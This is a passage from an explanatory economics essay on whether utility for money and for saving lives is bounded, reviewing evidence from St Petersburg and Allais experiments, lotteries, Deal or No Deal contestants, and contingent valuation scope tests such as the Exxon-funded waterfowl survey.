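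Cox and Sadiraj describe a real-money version of the St Petersburg game that removes doubt about whether the prizes would be paid. Subjects could buy any of nine games, which allowed from one to nine coin tosses. A game of up to N tosses paid 2^n euros if the first head came on toss n and nothing if no head came. It cost 25 cents less than its average payout of N euros, and the top prize across all the games was €512. Subjects refused 47 per cent of the games, and the researchers estimated that between 30 and 67 per cent of subjects were not indifferent to risk.

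Falling marginal utility of wealth is a poor explanation for many of these refusals. A person with logarithmic utility and only €100 would accept each of the first five games. Refusing all nine suggests another cause, such as dislike of losing one's own money or giving too little weight to the longer runs of tails. The experiment shows that many people avoid even slightly favourable gambles, but its prizes are too small to show whether their utility for money is bounded.

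### Allais's millions

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two hypothetical choices with prizes worth millions of dollars today. In the first, option A is a sure X, and option B offers an 89 per cent chance of X, a 10 per cent chance of 5X and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, A is an 11 per cent chance of X, and B is a 10 per cent chance of 5X. If winning nothing has zero utility, an expected utility maximiser prefers A in both cases if u(5X) is less than 1.1 times u(X), and B in both if it is more.

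If X is $3.25 million, Allais's original sum in today's money, this test is quite sensitive to η. For someone with $20,000 and logarithmic utility, winning 5X adds 31 per cent more utility than winning X, so she chooses B both times. If η = 2, it adds only half a per cent more, so she chooses A both times. But many people choose A in the first case and B in the second, which no utility function can explain. In an earlier survey with the usual hypothetical sums, 59 per cent chose B twice, 29 per cent chose A and then B, and only 6 per cent chose A twice.

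In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) repeated the choices with 955 students in Nairobi. They set X at 100 shillings (about $0.80) or 10,000 shillings (about $80). At the higher stakes, the top prize was worth four to five months of the average participant's income. Participants choosing for real money made only one choice each, so these results compare different groups of participants.

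| Stakes | Chose A in the first case | Chose A in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 15% | 5% |
| Low, imagined | 28% | 11% |
| High, real | 56% | 32% |
| High, imagined | 48% | 17% |

Raising the real stakes made people much more cautious in both cases. The increase from 5 to 32 per cent in the second case is some evidence that a fivefold prize is worth relatively less when the prizes are large. But the gap between the two cases also grew, from 10 to 24 percentage points. Expected utility theory implies no gap at any stakes, so part of the change must come from something other than the utility of money, such as the special appeal of certainty. When the prizes are hypothetical millions, some people may also have only a vague sense of how one fortune differs from five, or might change an answer if they noticed how the two choices were related.

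Even if people always became cautious at high enough stakes, this would not show that their utility is bounded. Suppose a prize of x dollars has value ln(1 + x), which is unbounded. In the first case, a person with this value function takes the gamble when X is below about $10 million and the sure thing when X is above that. Multiplying the prize by five always adds the same amount of value, but that amount is a smaller share of the sure thing's value as X grows.

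Holt and Laury warned against relying on hypothetical choices because their subjects did not react to the size of imaginary stakes. But Gneezy and colleagues found that people's choices with large imaginary stakes predicted their choices with large real stakes better than their choices with small real stakes did. Their subjects became more cautious as imaginary prizes grew, but less so than with real prizes. In both experiments, people underestimated how cautious they would be with large amounts of real money, so surveys about millions probably understate people's caution.

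### Jackpots of hundreds of millions

Lotteries offer ordinary people prizes far larger than any laboratory could fund, and ticket sales surge when jackpots reach hundreds of millions of dollars. This is weak evidence that people still care a great deal about the difference between $100 million and $1 billion, because utility for money can hardly explain why they buy tickets at all.

Suppose a $2 ticket has a 1-in-300-million chance of winning $1 billion, roughly the odds in the largest American lotteries. Ignoring taxes, smaller prizes and the risk of sharing the jackpot, it pays $3.33 on average. To someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, the ticket is worth about a third of a cent, and if η = 2, about a thirtieth of a cent. With isoelastic utility, she would buy it for the money only if η were below about 0.06, far lower than the estimates from wellbeing surveys or savings.

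People may buy lottery tickets because they overestimate tiny chances or enjoy imagining a win. Either explanation is consistent with bounded utility. If a person with η = 2 treats the chance of winning as 1 in 50,000, the ticket is worth its price to her. A surge in sales when the jackpot grows is slightly harder to reconcile with bounded utility, because at η = 2 a jackpot of $1 billion is worth only 0.1 per cent more than one of $100 million. But large jackpots also bring news coverage, office syndicates and new players, any of which could raise sales even if players placed no value on the extra money. If sales stopped responding to larger jackpots, that wouldn't prove that utility is bounded, because more players mean a greater chance of sharing the prize.

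Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2010), in *Incentive Effects on Risk Attitude in Small Probability Prospects*, offered students in Lyon a 10 per cent chance of either €10 or €100, with different students facing each prize. On average, they valued the chance of €10 at 1.66 times its average payout and the chance of €100 at 0.96 times its average payout, so a prize ten times as large made the gamble worth only about six times as much. When the prize was €10, 35 of 40 students paid more than the average payout, compared with 12 of 32 when it was €100.

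Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the change to the value of money, because prospect theory assumes that the weight on a 10 per cent chance doesn't depend on the prize. They suggest that marginal utility may rise over the first few euros before it falls. Fehr-Duda and colleagues would instead explain the result by a lower weight on the chance of a large prize. The experiment tested only one probability, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, because a lower weight and a lower value reduce the gamble's worth in the same way.

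## What do game shows with very large prizes reveal?

The students in Lyon could win at most €100. Television game shows offer ordinary people hundreds of thousands of euros, and occasionally millions, at odds much easier to judge than a lottery's. Several teams of economists have studied the show Deal or No Deal because its contestants repeatedly choose between a sure sum and a simple gamble.

### The rules of Deal or No Deal

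*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) describes the original Dutch version of the game show with that name. A contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, containing prizes from one cent to €5 million, and owns whatever is inside. She opens six of the others, which reveals six prizes she has not won. A "banker" then offers to buy her briefcase. She can say "deal" and take the money, which ends the game, or say "no deal", open more briefcases and hear a new offer. The first offer is usually less than 10 per cent of the average remaining prize, and offers approach 100 per cent in the late rounds. By the ninth offer only two prizes remain, and her briefcase is equally likely to contain either.

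If a contestant refuses the last offer, the gamble must be worth more to her than the offer. If she accepts, it is worth no more than the offer. If her utility is isoelastic, refusing therefore puts an upper limit on η and accepting puts a lower limit on it. A contestant who refuses several offers and then accepts one reveals both limits. Earlier offers are harder to interpret because refusing one also keeps the chance of a better offer later.

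### A refused offer of €33,000

In May 2005, a housekeeper on the Italian version of the show had two boxes left, one with €1 and the other with €100,000. She refused the banker's offer of €33,000 and won €1 (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2010, *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*). The show pays every winner at least €50, so she faced an even chance of €50 or €100,000.

The table gives the sure sum that this gamble is worth under three utility functions. The answer depends on how much other money she has in mind, so each column assumes a different amount. The average contestant earned about €18,000 a year, and €180,000 is a rough figure for lifetime resources.

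| Utility | Prize alone | With €18,000 | With €180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | €50,025 | €50,025 | €50,025 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | €2,236 | €28,151 | €44,531 |
| η = 2 | €100 | €13,310 | €39,167 |

A person who values every euro equally refuses €33,000 in place of an equal chance of €50 or €100,000. A person with logarithmic utility and no other money should accept, because the gamble is worth only √(50 × 100,000), or €2,236, to her. If she counts €18,000 of other wealth, the gamble is worth √(18,050 × 118,000) − 18,000, or €28,151, because winning only €50 no longer leaves her with almost nothing. She should still accept the offer. If she counts €180,000, she should refuse it even at η = 2, which represents more risk aversion than logarithmic utility.

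Her refusal implies that η is below 0.38 if she considers the prize alone, below 0.77 if she counts €18,000 and below 3.25 if she counts €180,000. If η is constant, the first two limits rule out a ceiling on utility, but the third does not.

### An average of about 1 in Italy

Bombardini and Trebbi analysed 252 episodes of the Italian show, in which 20 boxes contain prizes of up to €500,000. Contestants who refused every offer would have won €52,560 on average, but the actual average was €29,436. They assumed that η is constant for each person and follows a bell curve across people. They set each contestant's other wealth at one year's income, which they estimated from the contestant's job and place of residence.

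They estimated η under three assumptions about how contestants think. The intervals and the last column below follow from their estimates.

| What contestants consider | Average η | 95% interval | Standard deviation between people | Share of people with η below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer and the remaining prizes | 0.88 | 0.79–0.98 | 0.53 | 59% |
| Later offers as well | 1.19 | 1.00–1.38 | 1.05 | 43% |
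| Clues in the offers as well | 1.37 | 1.12–1.61 | 1.28 | 39% |

The second assumption raises the estimate because a contestant who expects good offers later has more reason to carry on, so one who stops anyway must be more cautious. The third applies because the Italian banker knows what is in each box and tends to offer more when the contestant holds a large prize. Statistical tests gave no reason to prefer this most elaborate model to the simpler ones.

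Bombardini and Trebbi conclude that logarithmic utility describes the average contestant well, and that people differ widely. But the first interval lies entirely below 1 and the third entirely above it, so whether the average contestant's utility is bounded depends on how far ahead we assume she looks.

The assumption about wealth matters even more. When Bombardini and Trebbi counted only the prizes as wealth, the average η fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, and when they counted ten years' income, it rose to between 3.2 and 4.0. One year's income fitted the choices best in two of the three models, but that doesn't show that contestants were thinking of their salaries.

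Among contestants with only small prizes left, the researchers could not reject η = 0, which means indifference to risk. They point out that expected utility needs near-indifference at small stakes to avoid the absurdities of Rabin's theorem. The evidence is thin, however, because the sample limited to choices with no prize above €25,000 had about 35 contestants, and η = 1 is also within the margin of error. A constant η also implies near-indifference at small stakes if people count their income. With logarithmic utility (η = 1) and €18,000 of other money, an even chance of €1,000 or nothing is worth €493.

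### Fitted curves with a ceiling

Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants, 51 of them in the Netherlands, 47 in Germany and 53 in the United States. The average prize at the start of a game was about €400,000 in the Dutch show, €25,000 in the German one and €100,000 in the American one. Post and colleagues used the utility function that Holt and Laury fitted to choices in the laboratory, but added the contestant's other wealth to each prize and estimated that wealth too.

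Like Holt and Laury's curve, the fitted curves for all three countries have a ceiling. The ceilings are low enough that a person with the Dutch curve would prefer about €75,000 for certain to an even chance of nothing or any prize, however large. The sum is about €44,000 for the German curve and €157,000 for the American one.

However, these curves describe the choices poorly. Post and colleagues found that both lucky and unlucky contestants kept playing longer than the curves predict. In the German sample, the curve fitted no better than the assumption that everyone takes any offer above the average remaining prize.

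### The effect of earlier luck

In the seventh round, a Dutch contestant, Frank, opened the briefcase with his last large prize, €500,000, and the average of his remaining prizes fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He then refused €3,500 when the average was €3,343, and refused a sure €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000. He won €10. On the German show, Susanne had €100,000 and €150,000 left when she turned down €125,000, exactly the average, and she won €150,000. A utility function with diminishing marginal utility throughout cannot explain either contestant's choices, because it would make them refuse these gambles.

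Frank and Susanne were extreme cases of a common pattern. Post and colleagues sorted contestants in each round by how good their remaining prizes were, and calculated how often each group accepted an offer.

| Country | Unlucky | Neither | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

Unlucky contestants accepted the banker's offers least often, even though those offers were more generous. Their smaller stakes don't explain this, because lucky contestants, who had the most at stake, would then have been the most cautious, and they were not.

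Prospect theory can explain the pattern if people are slow to change their reference point. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000, and players have the typical degrees of curvature and loss aversion that Kahneman and Tversky reported. A player who compares the outcomes with €50,000 values the gamble at about €44,000, because she dislikes the possible loss more than she likes the possible gain. A player who expected a fortune and still compares the outcomes with €75,000 sees only losses, and values the gamble at about €52,000 because people tend to take risks to escape a loss. A player who expected little and compares the outcomes with €25,000 sees only gains, and values the gamble at about €48,000.

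A model of this type correctly predicted 85 per cent of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76 per cent for the curve with a ceiling, and it also did better in the other two countries. Its value function has no ceiling only because Post and colleagues assumed the usual power form.

### Does the ceiling move with the prizes?

On a television show, a contestant's stakes always rise and fall with her luck. To separate the effects of the two, Post and colleagues had 80 students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam play the game in front of an audience, with the prizes and offers from real Dutch episodes. They divided the amounts by 10,000 for half of the students and by 1,000 for the other half, making the average prize about €40 for the first group and €400 for the second.

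Students behaved almost identically in the small and large games. In both, they stopped in round 6.9 on average, and the highest offer they refused averaged about 82 per cent of the average remaining prize. But the fitted utility curves were very different. The curve for the small game implies that a student would prefer a sure €36 to an even chance of nothing or any prize, however large. For the large game, the sure amount is about €370.

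If extra money stopped being valuable to these students above some amount, multiplying the prizes by ten should not change that amount. The fitted ceiling seems to come from students judging each sum against what they had expected to win, so it is weak evidence about the utility of money itself. The same probably applies to the ceilings of €44,000 to €157,000 for television contestants.

A larger comparison supports this reading. Van den Assem's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Deal or No Deal?*, covers about 6,400 choices by more than 1,100 contestants on ten versions of the show in seven countries. Contestants reacted strongly when their prizes rose or fell relative to the opening average, but differences in the opening average between shows had only a weak effect.

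### Australian contestants and older shows

Two of the ten versions were Australian, with average prizes of A$154,885 and A$19,112. Other researchers have studied the Australian show separately. In *Deal or No Deal, That is the Question*, Brooks, Faff and colleagues (2009) found that risk aversion generally increases with the stakes, and that people differ considerably in how willing they are to take risks even when the stakes are very high. Within a show, the stakes rise when a contestant is lucky, so the increase in risk aversion may partly reflect changed expectations. In *Decision Making under Risk in Deal or No Deal*, De Roos and Sarafidis calculated limits on risk aversion for each of 399 contestants and also found large differences between people.

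Some Australian contestants who accept a deal can then gamble again, starting from a sure sum. Mulino, Scheelings and colleagues (2009), in *Does Risk-Aversion Vary with Decision-Frame?*, found that the same people's estimated risk aversion differed between these extra rounds and the normal ones. Post and colleagues note that de Roos and Sarafidis found similar risk attitudes in both. If Mulino and colleagues are right, a single utility function for money can't describe even one contestant's choices within a single show.

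Estimates from older game shows vary much more. Bombardini and Trebbi summarise three of them:

- In Card Sharks, contestants bet on whether the next card would be higher or lower than the last. Robert Gertner estimated η at 4.8 in 1993, from stakes of up to $16,000.
- In Jeopardy!, contestants bet on answering a quiz question correctly. Andrew Metrick could not reject indifference to risk in 1995.
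- In Lingo, contestants drew balls from an urn. In 2001, Roel Beetsma and Peter Schotman got estimates well above 3 when they assumed incomes similar to those of the Italian contestants.

Bombardini and Trebbi suggest that the two high estimates may come from the difficulty of working out the odds. A contestant who underestimates her chance of winning will look more risk averse than she is. Jeopardy! has the opposite problem, because a contestant who is overconfident about her knowledge will bet boldly even if she dislikes risk. Her bet depends on her own estimate of the odds, which the researcher cannot see. Deal or No Deal largely avoids both problems, since anyone can count the remaining prizes.

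### Why studies of the same game disagree

Even with simple odds, the estimates depend heavily on researchers' assumptions. When Bombardini and Trebbi applied their method to 47 Dutch episodes, they estimated the average η at 0.38 assuming contestants ignored later offers, and at 2.00 assuming they took them into account. Leaving out a few early refusals lowered the second figure to 1.42. For 47 American episodes, the two estimates were 0.25 and 0.64.

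Whether utility appears bounded also depends on the formula researchers fit. Post and colleagues describe a 2007 study of the Italian show, by Fabrizio Botti and others, in which an exponential utility function fitted significantly better than one with a constant η. The exponential function always has a ceiling, while the constant η that Bombardini and Trebbi estimated for the same show could be above or below 1. Post and colleagues also cite work showing that the ranking of rival theories depends heavily on how researchers model contestants' mistakes.

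The contestants may not be typical of other people. The Italian producers looked for telegenic applicants and turned away those who seemed to have high incomes. They first recruited through cultural associations and later took applications from viewers. If the show had attracted gamblers, contestants should have become bolder after the change, but Bombardini and Trebbi found no sign of this. American producers also choose people partly for their looks and personality.

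Contestants decide within minutes, in front of a studio audience and millions of viewers, often with advice from a friend or relative. Post and colleagues think the choices are more considered than these conditions suggest, because contestants have had plenty of time beforehand to imagine what they would do. The money is also a windfall. The Italian housekeeper went home with almost nothing but was no poorer than before, and she might never have risked €33,000 of her own savings on the same gamble. Windfalls probably make people bolder, in which case the shows underestimate η for decisions about money people already have.

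### Why an average near 1 cannot settle the question

Isoelastic utility has a ceiling only if η is above 1, so an estimate near 1 is the least helpful for deciding whether there is one. Suppose a contestant has two equally likely prizes left, €50 and €500,000, and counts €18,000 of other money. The gamble is worth about €86,000 to her if η is 0.95 (no ceiling) and about €72,000 if η is 1.05 (a ceiling). Her response to an offer of €80,000 would show which value is right if we knew how much other money she counted. But if η is 0.95 and she counts only €11,300, the gamble is also worth about €72,000. An error of €6,700 in her assumed wealth is enough to hide the difference, and Bombardini and Trebbi had to infer contestants' incomes from their jobs and home towns.

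The final offers in the Italian show are just as inconclusive. Out of 78 decisions on these offers, η = 0 predicts 35 correctly, η = 1 predicts 54, η = 1.8 predicts 59 and η = 3 predicts 57. The results show that most contestants are averse to risk but hardly distinguish logarithmic utility from a function with a low ceiling.

The average also hides differences between people. If the bell curve is right, between 39 and 59 per cent of the Italian contestants have η below 1, and a better estimate of the average wouldn't change that.

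Larger prizes reveal more about η only if the banker's offer is in the right range. The biggest winner in Van den Assem's data from the Netherlands, Belgium and Australia was a Dutch contestant called Helma. In 2005 she accepted €1,495,000 when the remaining prizes were €1,000, €75,000, €2.5 million and €5 million. If she took into account €25,000 of other money, about the median Dutch household income, and ignored later offers, her acceptance shows only that η was at least 0.28. It would have shown that η was above 1 only if the offer had been below about €400,000.

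## Does willingness to pay rise with the number of animals or lives saved?

Much of the evidence about how people value saving lives comes from surveys of willingness to pay, which ask for the maximum people would pay for a programme that saves a given number of animals or people. If that amount stopped rising with the number saved, the value of saving lives might have a ceiling. In some surveys it hardly rises at all, but people can give such answers for reasons unrelated to a ceiling.

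Researchers usually study this with contingent valuation, a survey method. They describe something that nobody sells, such as a rule protecting wild birds, explain how people would pay for it, and ask either how much they would pay or whether they would pay a given price. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes the method as a way to estimate the value people place on things simply because they exist. Economists can infer what a fishing trip is worth from what anglers spend on it, but someone in Atlanta who cares about ducks in Texas may never spend anything on them.

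In a scope test, researchers ask one group what they would pay for a small amount of a good and another group what they would pay for a larger amount. The survey passes if the second group's answers are higher by more than chance would explain. Scope insensitivity means that answers change little or not at all when the quantity changes greatly. Researchers use separate groups because someone who has already named a price for a small programme may name a higher one for a larger programme just to be consistent.

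### The bird study

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the government to use contingent valuation to put a price on the damage, and paid for research on whether the method was accurate. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes the result. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass.

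The questionnaire said that migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. A new regulation would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost. The questionnaire asked how much the household would agree to pay at most each year in higher prices. The three versions differed only in how many deaths the covers would prevent, stated both as a number and as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route.

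The researchers randomly assigned the versions to 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls. They excluded 350 answers: 206 that named no sum, 95 that gave $0 because the person objected to some part of the question, and 49 that were very large for the person's income or distorted the statistics.

| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the birds, as described | Answers used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
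| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Saving 100 times as many birds raised mean willingness to pay by 10 per cent and left the median unchanged. Desvousges and colleagues found no significant difference between the three distributions of answers, and calculated that their samples would have to at least double for the small differences to become significant. Judging by the spread of the answers, the gap between the largest and smallest programmes was $8, give or take about $29. The true rise could therefore be almost 50 per cent, but nowhere near 100-fold.

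A companion survey asked about centres that would limit the damage from oil spills. People offered an average of $144 for centres that handled only spills under 50,000 gallons, and $95 for the same centres plus others for larger spills.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, found faults in both surveys. Shoppers filled in the questionnaires quickly and by themselves, many of them were young, and little about them predicted their answers. A few huge sums also strongly influenced the means. When he left the extremes out of the averages, the payment rose significantly with the percentage of birds saved, from about $48 to about $65. But even these averages did not rise at every step, and Carson accepts that the study counts as evidence of insensitivity. Respondents in the oil-spill survey read that the centres would prevent 90 per cent of the damage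 from small spills but only 75 per cent from large ones, so the larger programme may have seemed less effective.

David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. For the three numbers of birds, median willingness to pay was $25, $30 and $50, and the means were $84, $62 and $122. They found no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson objected that their test ignored the order of the three numbers and could hardly detect an effect with so few people. He found that the logarithm of willingness to pay rose with the number of birds.

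### Paying for a part and for the whole

In 1984, before the oil spill, Kahneman reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. The claim became the best-known criticism of contingent valuation. Kahneman repeated it in 1992 with the economist Jack Knetsch, but neither published a statistical test of it. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people offered about 50 per cent more for the whole province.

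In 1992 Kahneman and Knetsch also reported a telephone survey of three groups. People in each group said how much they would pay for one good, and those in the first two groups then said how much of that amount should go to a narrower part of the good.

| Good | Group asked first about the environment (66 people) | Group asked first about disasters (78) | Group asked only about rescue (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
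| Environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Better disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | – |
| Better rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The three opening answers are similar, even though the goods become narrower. The value people put on rescue equipment ranges from $14 to $123, depending on what they had considered first. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a worthy cause, not for the good itself.

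Carson replies that people who heard "environmental services" had little reason to think this included disaster preparedness, so the first two opening answers don't compare a whole with its part. He also points out that economic theory predicts a lower value for a good that comes late in a list, since people have already committed money and may regard the earlier goods as substitutes. The money already committed can't explain much of the drop, because $136 hardly changes what a household can afford. Substitution would have to explain nearly all of it, making rescue equipment worth about a ninth as much to someone who also gets the other services, and the survey can't show whether that is true.

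### The panel and the dispute

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked five economists and a survey researcher for advice. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that contingent valuation surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point for courts if they met strict conditions, including a scope test with separate groups. They also recommended asking people to vote yes or no on a programme with a stated cost.

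In 1994 Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman said the main anomaly of contingent valuation was that willingness to pay did not respond to quantity. They said its defenders had run no tests comparable to those of Kahneman and Exxon's researchers. Hanemann defended the method in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994), published in the same journal. He described how surveys could be made reliable by sampling better, wording questions more clearly and asking people to vote on a specific tax. Carson and Robert Mitchell had already blamed the insensitivity to quantity on vague descriptions and on programmes that people did not believe in.

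Carson then listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different answers for different amounts of a good. In one, McDaniels asked about preventing different numbers of deaths in car accidents. In 19 of the studies, much of the value came from people who would never use the good themselves, the case in which critics expected the method to fail.

Carson's list refutes the claim that contingent valuation always fails the scope test, but it doesn't show how often surveys pass. He included any study with a significant difference at the 10 per cent level, even if other comparisons in it failed. He also included his own reanalyses of data that the original researchers had read as failures. Researchers whose surveys showed no difference may also have been less likely to publish them.

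Smith and Osborne's *Do Contingent Valuation Estimates Pass a 'Scope' Test?* pooled estimates from many surveys of what people would pay for clearer air in national parks. According to Carson, the payments rose systematically with the size of the improvement. This is better evidence than a count of significant tests, although it covers only one kind of good.

More recent surveys still give mixed results. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an Arctic oil spill of one of four sizes. At first, only the payments for the small and very large spills differed significantly from each other. Payments were more sensitive to spill size when the researchers accounted for whether people believed the programme would work, excluded some respondents based on follow-up questions, and assumed that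 each further reduction in damage was worth less than the last. They concluded that insensitivity alone is not enough to reject a survey.

### How large should the response be?

A survey can pass a scope test even if payments rise only slightly with quantity. The last column below, calculated from the two columns before it, gives the elasticity, which is the percentage by which the payment rises when the quantity rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 1 means payments are proportional to quantity.

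| Survey | Rise in quantity | Rise in payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird study, means | 100-fold | 1.1-fold | 0.02 |
| Thinking-aloud version, Carson's analysis | 100-fold | 2-fold | 0.15 |
| One wilderness area against all 57 | about 10-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.44 |

The second and third surveys pass. The third, by Diamond and colleagues, asked separate groups what they would pay to protect either one wilderness area or 57 areas with about ten times as much land. The payments in these two surveys fit power functions with positive exponents, which have no ceiling. So if the payments measure utility, the weak response that critics complain about would not by itself imply that utility is bounded.

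The adding-up test checks whether willingness to pay rises by a consistent amount. Suppose a household would pay at most $80 to save the first 2,000 birds and, having paid, at most $8 more to save another 198,000. It should then pay exactly $88 to save all 200,000, because each payment leaves it just as well off as before. This holds for any consistent preferences, whether or not utility is bounded. To run the test, researchers need another group who believe that the first 2,000 birds are already safe and are asked to pay for the rest, which the bird study did not have. If such a group also offered about $80, the two parts would total $160, compared with $88 for the whole, and no utility function could explain the difference.

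Diamond argues that theory can also predict how much more people should pay for the larger programme. Suppose people care only about how many birds are alive, and each bird matters less when there are more of them. Losing a second 2,000 birds is then at least as bad as losing the first 2,000, so preventing 200,000 deaths must be worth at least 100 times as much as preventing 2,000. Carson objects that this treats rescuing birds from oil as no different from breeding as many extra birds. People may care about the rescue itself, and the first rescues may matter most to them. He adds that Diamond's condition can fail under a slightly different utility function. Smith and Osborne warn in their abstract that such tests depend heavily on their assumptions.

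The objection also affects whether flat payments suggest a ceiling on utility. If utility depends on the number of birds alive, and each extra bird is worth less than the last, payments should rise at least 100-fold whether or not utility is bounded. A ceiling can flatten payments only if utility depends on the number of birds rescued, counting up from zero.

Economists still disagree about what counts as an adequate response to the size of the damage. In 2012 Desvousges and two co-authors returned to the panel's warning that an inadequate response was one of the faults that would make a survey "unreliable". *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop, Hanemann and colleagues, 2016) replied to their reading of the panel.

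### Paying to reduce one's own risk of death

Theory makes a much firmer prediction when people pay to make their own death less likely. Suppose that someone survives the year with probability 1 − p, has utility u(w) from wealth w if she lives and has zero utility if she dies. The most she would pay, t, to raise her chance of surviving by Δ satisfies

(1 − p + Δ) × u(w − t) = (1 − p) × u(w).

When t is a small part of her wealth, this gives t ≈ Δ × u(w) / ((1 − p) × u′(w)), where u′ is marginal utility. So her payment should be almost exactly proportional to Δ. Suppose she has $50,000 and would pay $100 to cut her risk by 1 in 100,000. If her utility is logarithmic, she should pay about $990 to cut it by 1 in 10,000. If η = 2, which puts a ceiling on her utility for money, she should pay about $980.

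Bounded and unbounded utility make the same prediction when only one life is at stake. The larger programme gives a higher probability of saving that life, so the levelling off of value can't explain why willingness to pay hardly rises. If someone offers $100 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and $120 for a reduction ten times as large, her answers imply that a statistical life is worth $10 million in the first case and $1.2 million in the second. Estimates of the value of a statistical life from such surveys would then depend on the size of the risk reduction the researchers chose.

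The evidence Carson reviews is mixed. In Lin and Milon's 1993 survey on food safety, willingness to pay doesn't seem to vary with the size of the risk. Carson suggests that the survey may have been too short, or that people may not have understood the small risks or believed that anyone could reduce them. Buzby, Ready and Hu found that people would pay more for larger cuts in the risk from pesticides on grapefruit when they chose from a card listing possible sums, but not when they said yes or no to a single price. Surveys about drinking water and hazardous waste also found significant differences in willingness to pay. Passing the scope test is a low standard here, since theory requires payments to be almost proportional to the reduction in risk.

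Probability weighting could explain some of the weak response. If people treat 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as much the same tiny chance, they will pay similar amounts to remove either. Some may also ignore the figures and pay for "safer food". People's answers can therefore be insensitive to the numbers even when their values cannot have levelled off, so flat payments for birds are weak evidence that the value of saving birds levels off.

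### Limited budgets or a real ceiling

Nobody can pay more than they have, so willingness to pay has a ceiling even if the value of saving lives doesn't. Suppose every bird saved adds the same utility and utility for money is logarithmic. A household on $35,000 that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would then pay about $7,200 to save 200,000, instead of $8,000. At η = 2 it would pay about $6,500. Limited income therefore can't explain an answer of $88 for 200,000 birds. People may also set aside a small sum each year for good causes, and their answers would stay flat once they had used it up. But that would reflect how they organise their spending, and they might still think it much better to save 200,000 birds than 2,000.

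Only a real levelling off in the value of saving more birds would support bounded utility. Suppose the value of saving *n* birds is 88 × (1 − e^(−n/834)) dollars, which has a ceiling of $88 and gives $80 for 2,000 birds. The household would get half of all the value it could ever get from saving birds by saving the first 580, out of a population of 8.5 million. After saving 2,000, it would pay only about $7 to save 2,000 more. This preference is possible, and Carson notes that economic theory doesn't rule out a utility function that becomes flat, but it is hard to see why a person who cares about dying birds would care so little about the next 2,000.

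People can usually explain why value levels off when it really does. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, respondents placed a high value on the first two rises in the water level and a much lower value on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

Even if the bird answers measure utility, they can't show that it is bounded. They fit a payment that grows without limit, rising by $4 each time the number of birds grows tenfold. That rule gives $80 for 2,000 birds, $84 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The first and last match the observed amounts, and the observed $78 for 20,000 birds is well within the margin of error.

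### Disbelief and guessing the cost

People pay less for a programme that they don't expect to work, and larger promises may be harder to believe. In Ready's 1990 survey, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they thought the full plan implausible. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg's results also suggest that disbelief hides some of the response to quantity. But disbelief is a poor explanation for the bird study, because all three versions described the same netting. If people valued each bird equally, they would have had to think the netting about 90 times less likely to work in the largest version than in the smallest.

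Another possible explanation is that the netting was identical in all three versions. In early tests of the questionnaires, many people estimated what the programmes would cost instead of what they were worth to them. The researchers added a sentence asking people to consider the value, but anyone who still named a fair share of the cost of the covers would give the same answer to every version. Carson describes a similar problem with a habitat that protects five endangered species. If researchers tell one group that buying it will save two of the species, people may reason that it will save all five anyway. Flat answers that arise in either way don't show whether the value of saving animals has a limit.

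### Giving, attitudes and bare numbers

Kahneman and Knetsch suggest that people pay for the moral satisfaction of giving. If that satisfaction is much the same whatever the money achieves, willingness to pay would barely rise with the number saved. Economists reply that motives don't matter if people would really pay. That is reasonable when a court wants to know what people would pay, but here the motive determines whether the payment measures the utility of contributing or the value people place on the lives saved. A person who gets a fixed amount of satisfaction from contributing may still think that each further life saved matters as much as the last. The explanation also fits the bird study imperfectly, because everyone would pay through higher prices whether or not they wanted to give.

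People may instead use the sum to express an attitude, as they would by marking a high number on a scale. The bird study contains some evidence for this. After Desvousges and colleagues controlled for age, hunting and how much people had read about waterfowl, people who agreed that any death of migratory waterfowl is a serious problem offered between $39 and $62 more than others, depending on the version of the survey. Someone who objects to any death has a reason to give the same high answer for 2,000 deaths as for 200,000. The sums also depended heavily on how researchers asked for them. In the oil-spill survey, 34 per cent of those offered the programme at $1,000 a year said yes, but only 3 per cent of those who chose their own figure named $1,000 or more. Saying yes to a good cause is easy when nobody will collect the money, and an answer given for that reason doesn't measure utility.

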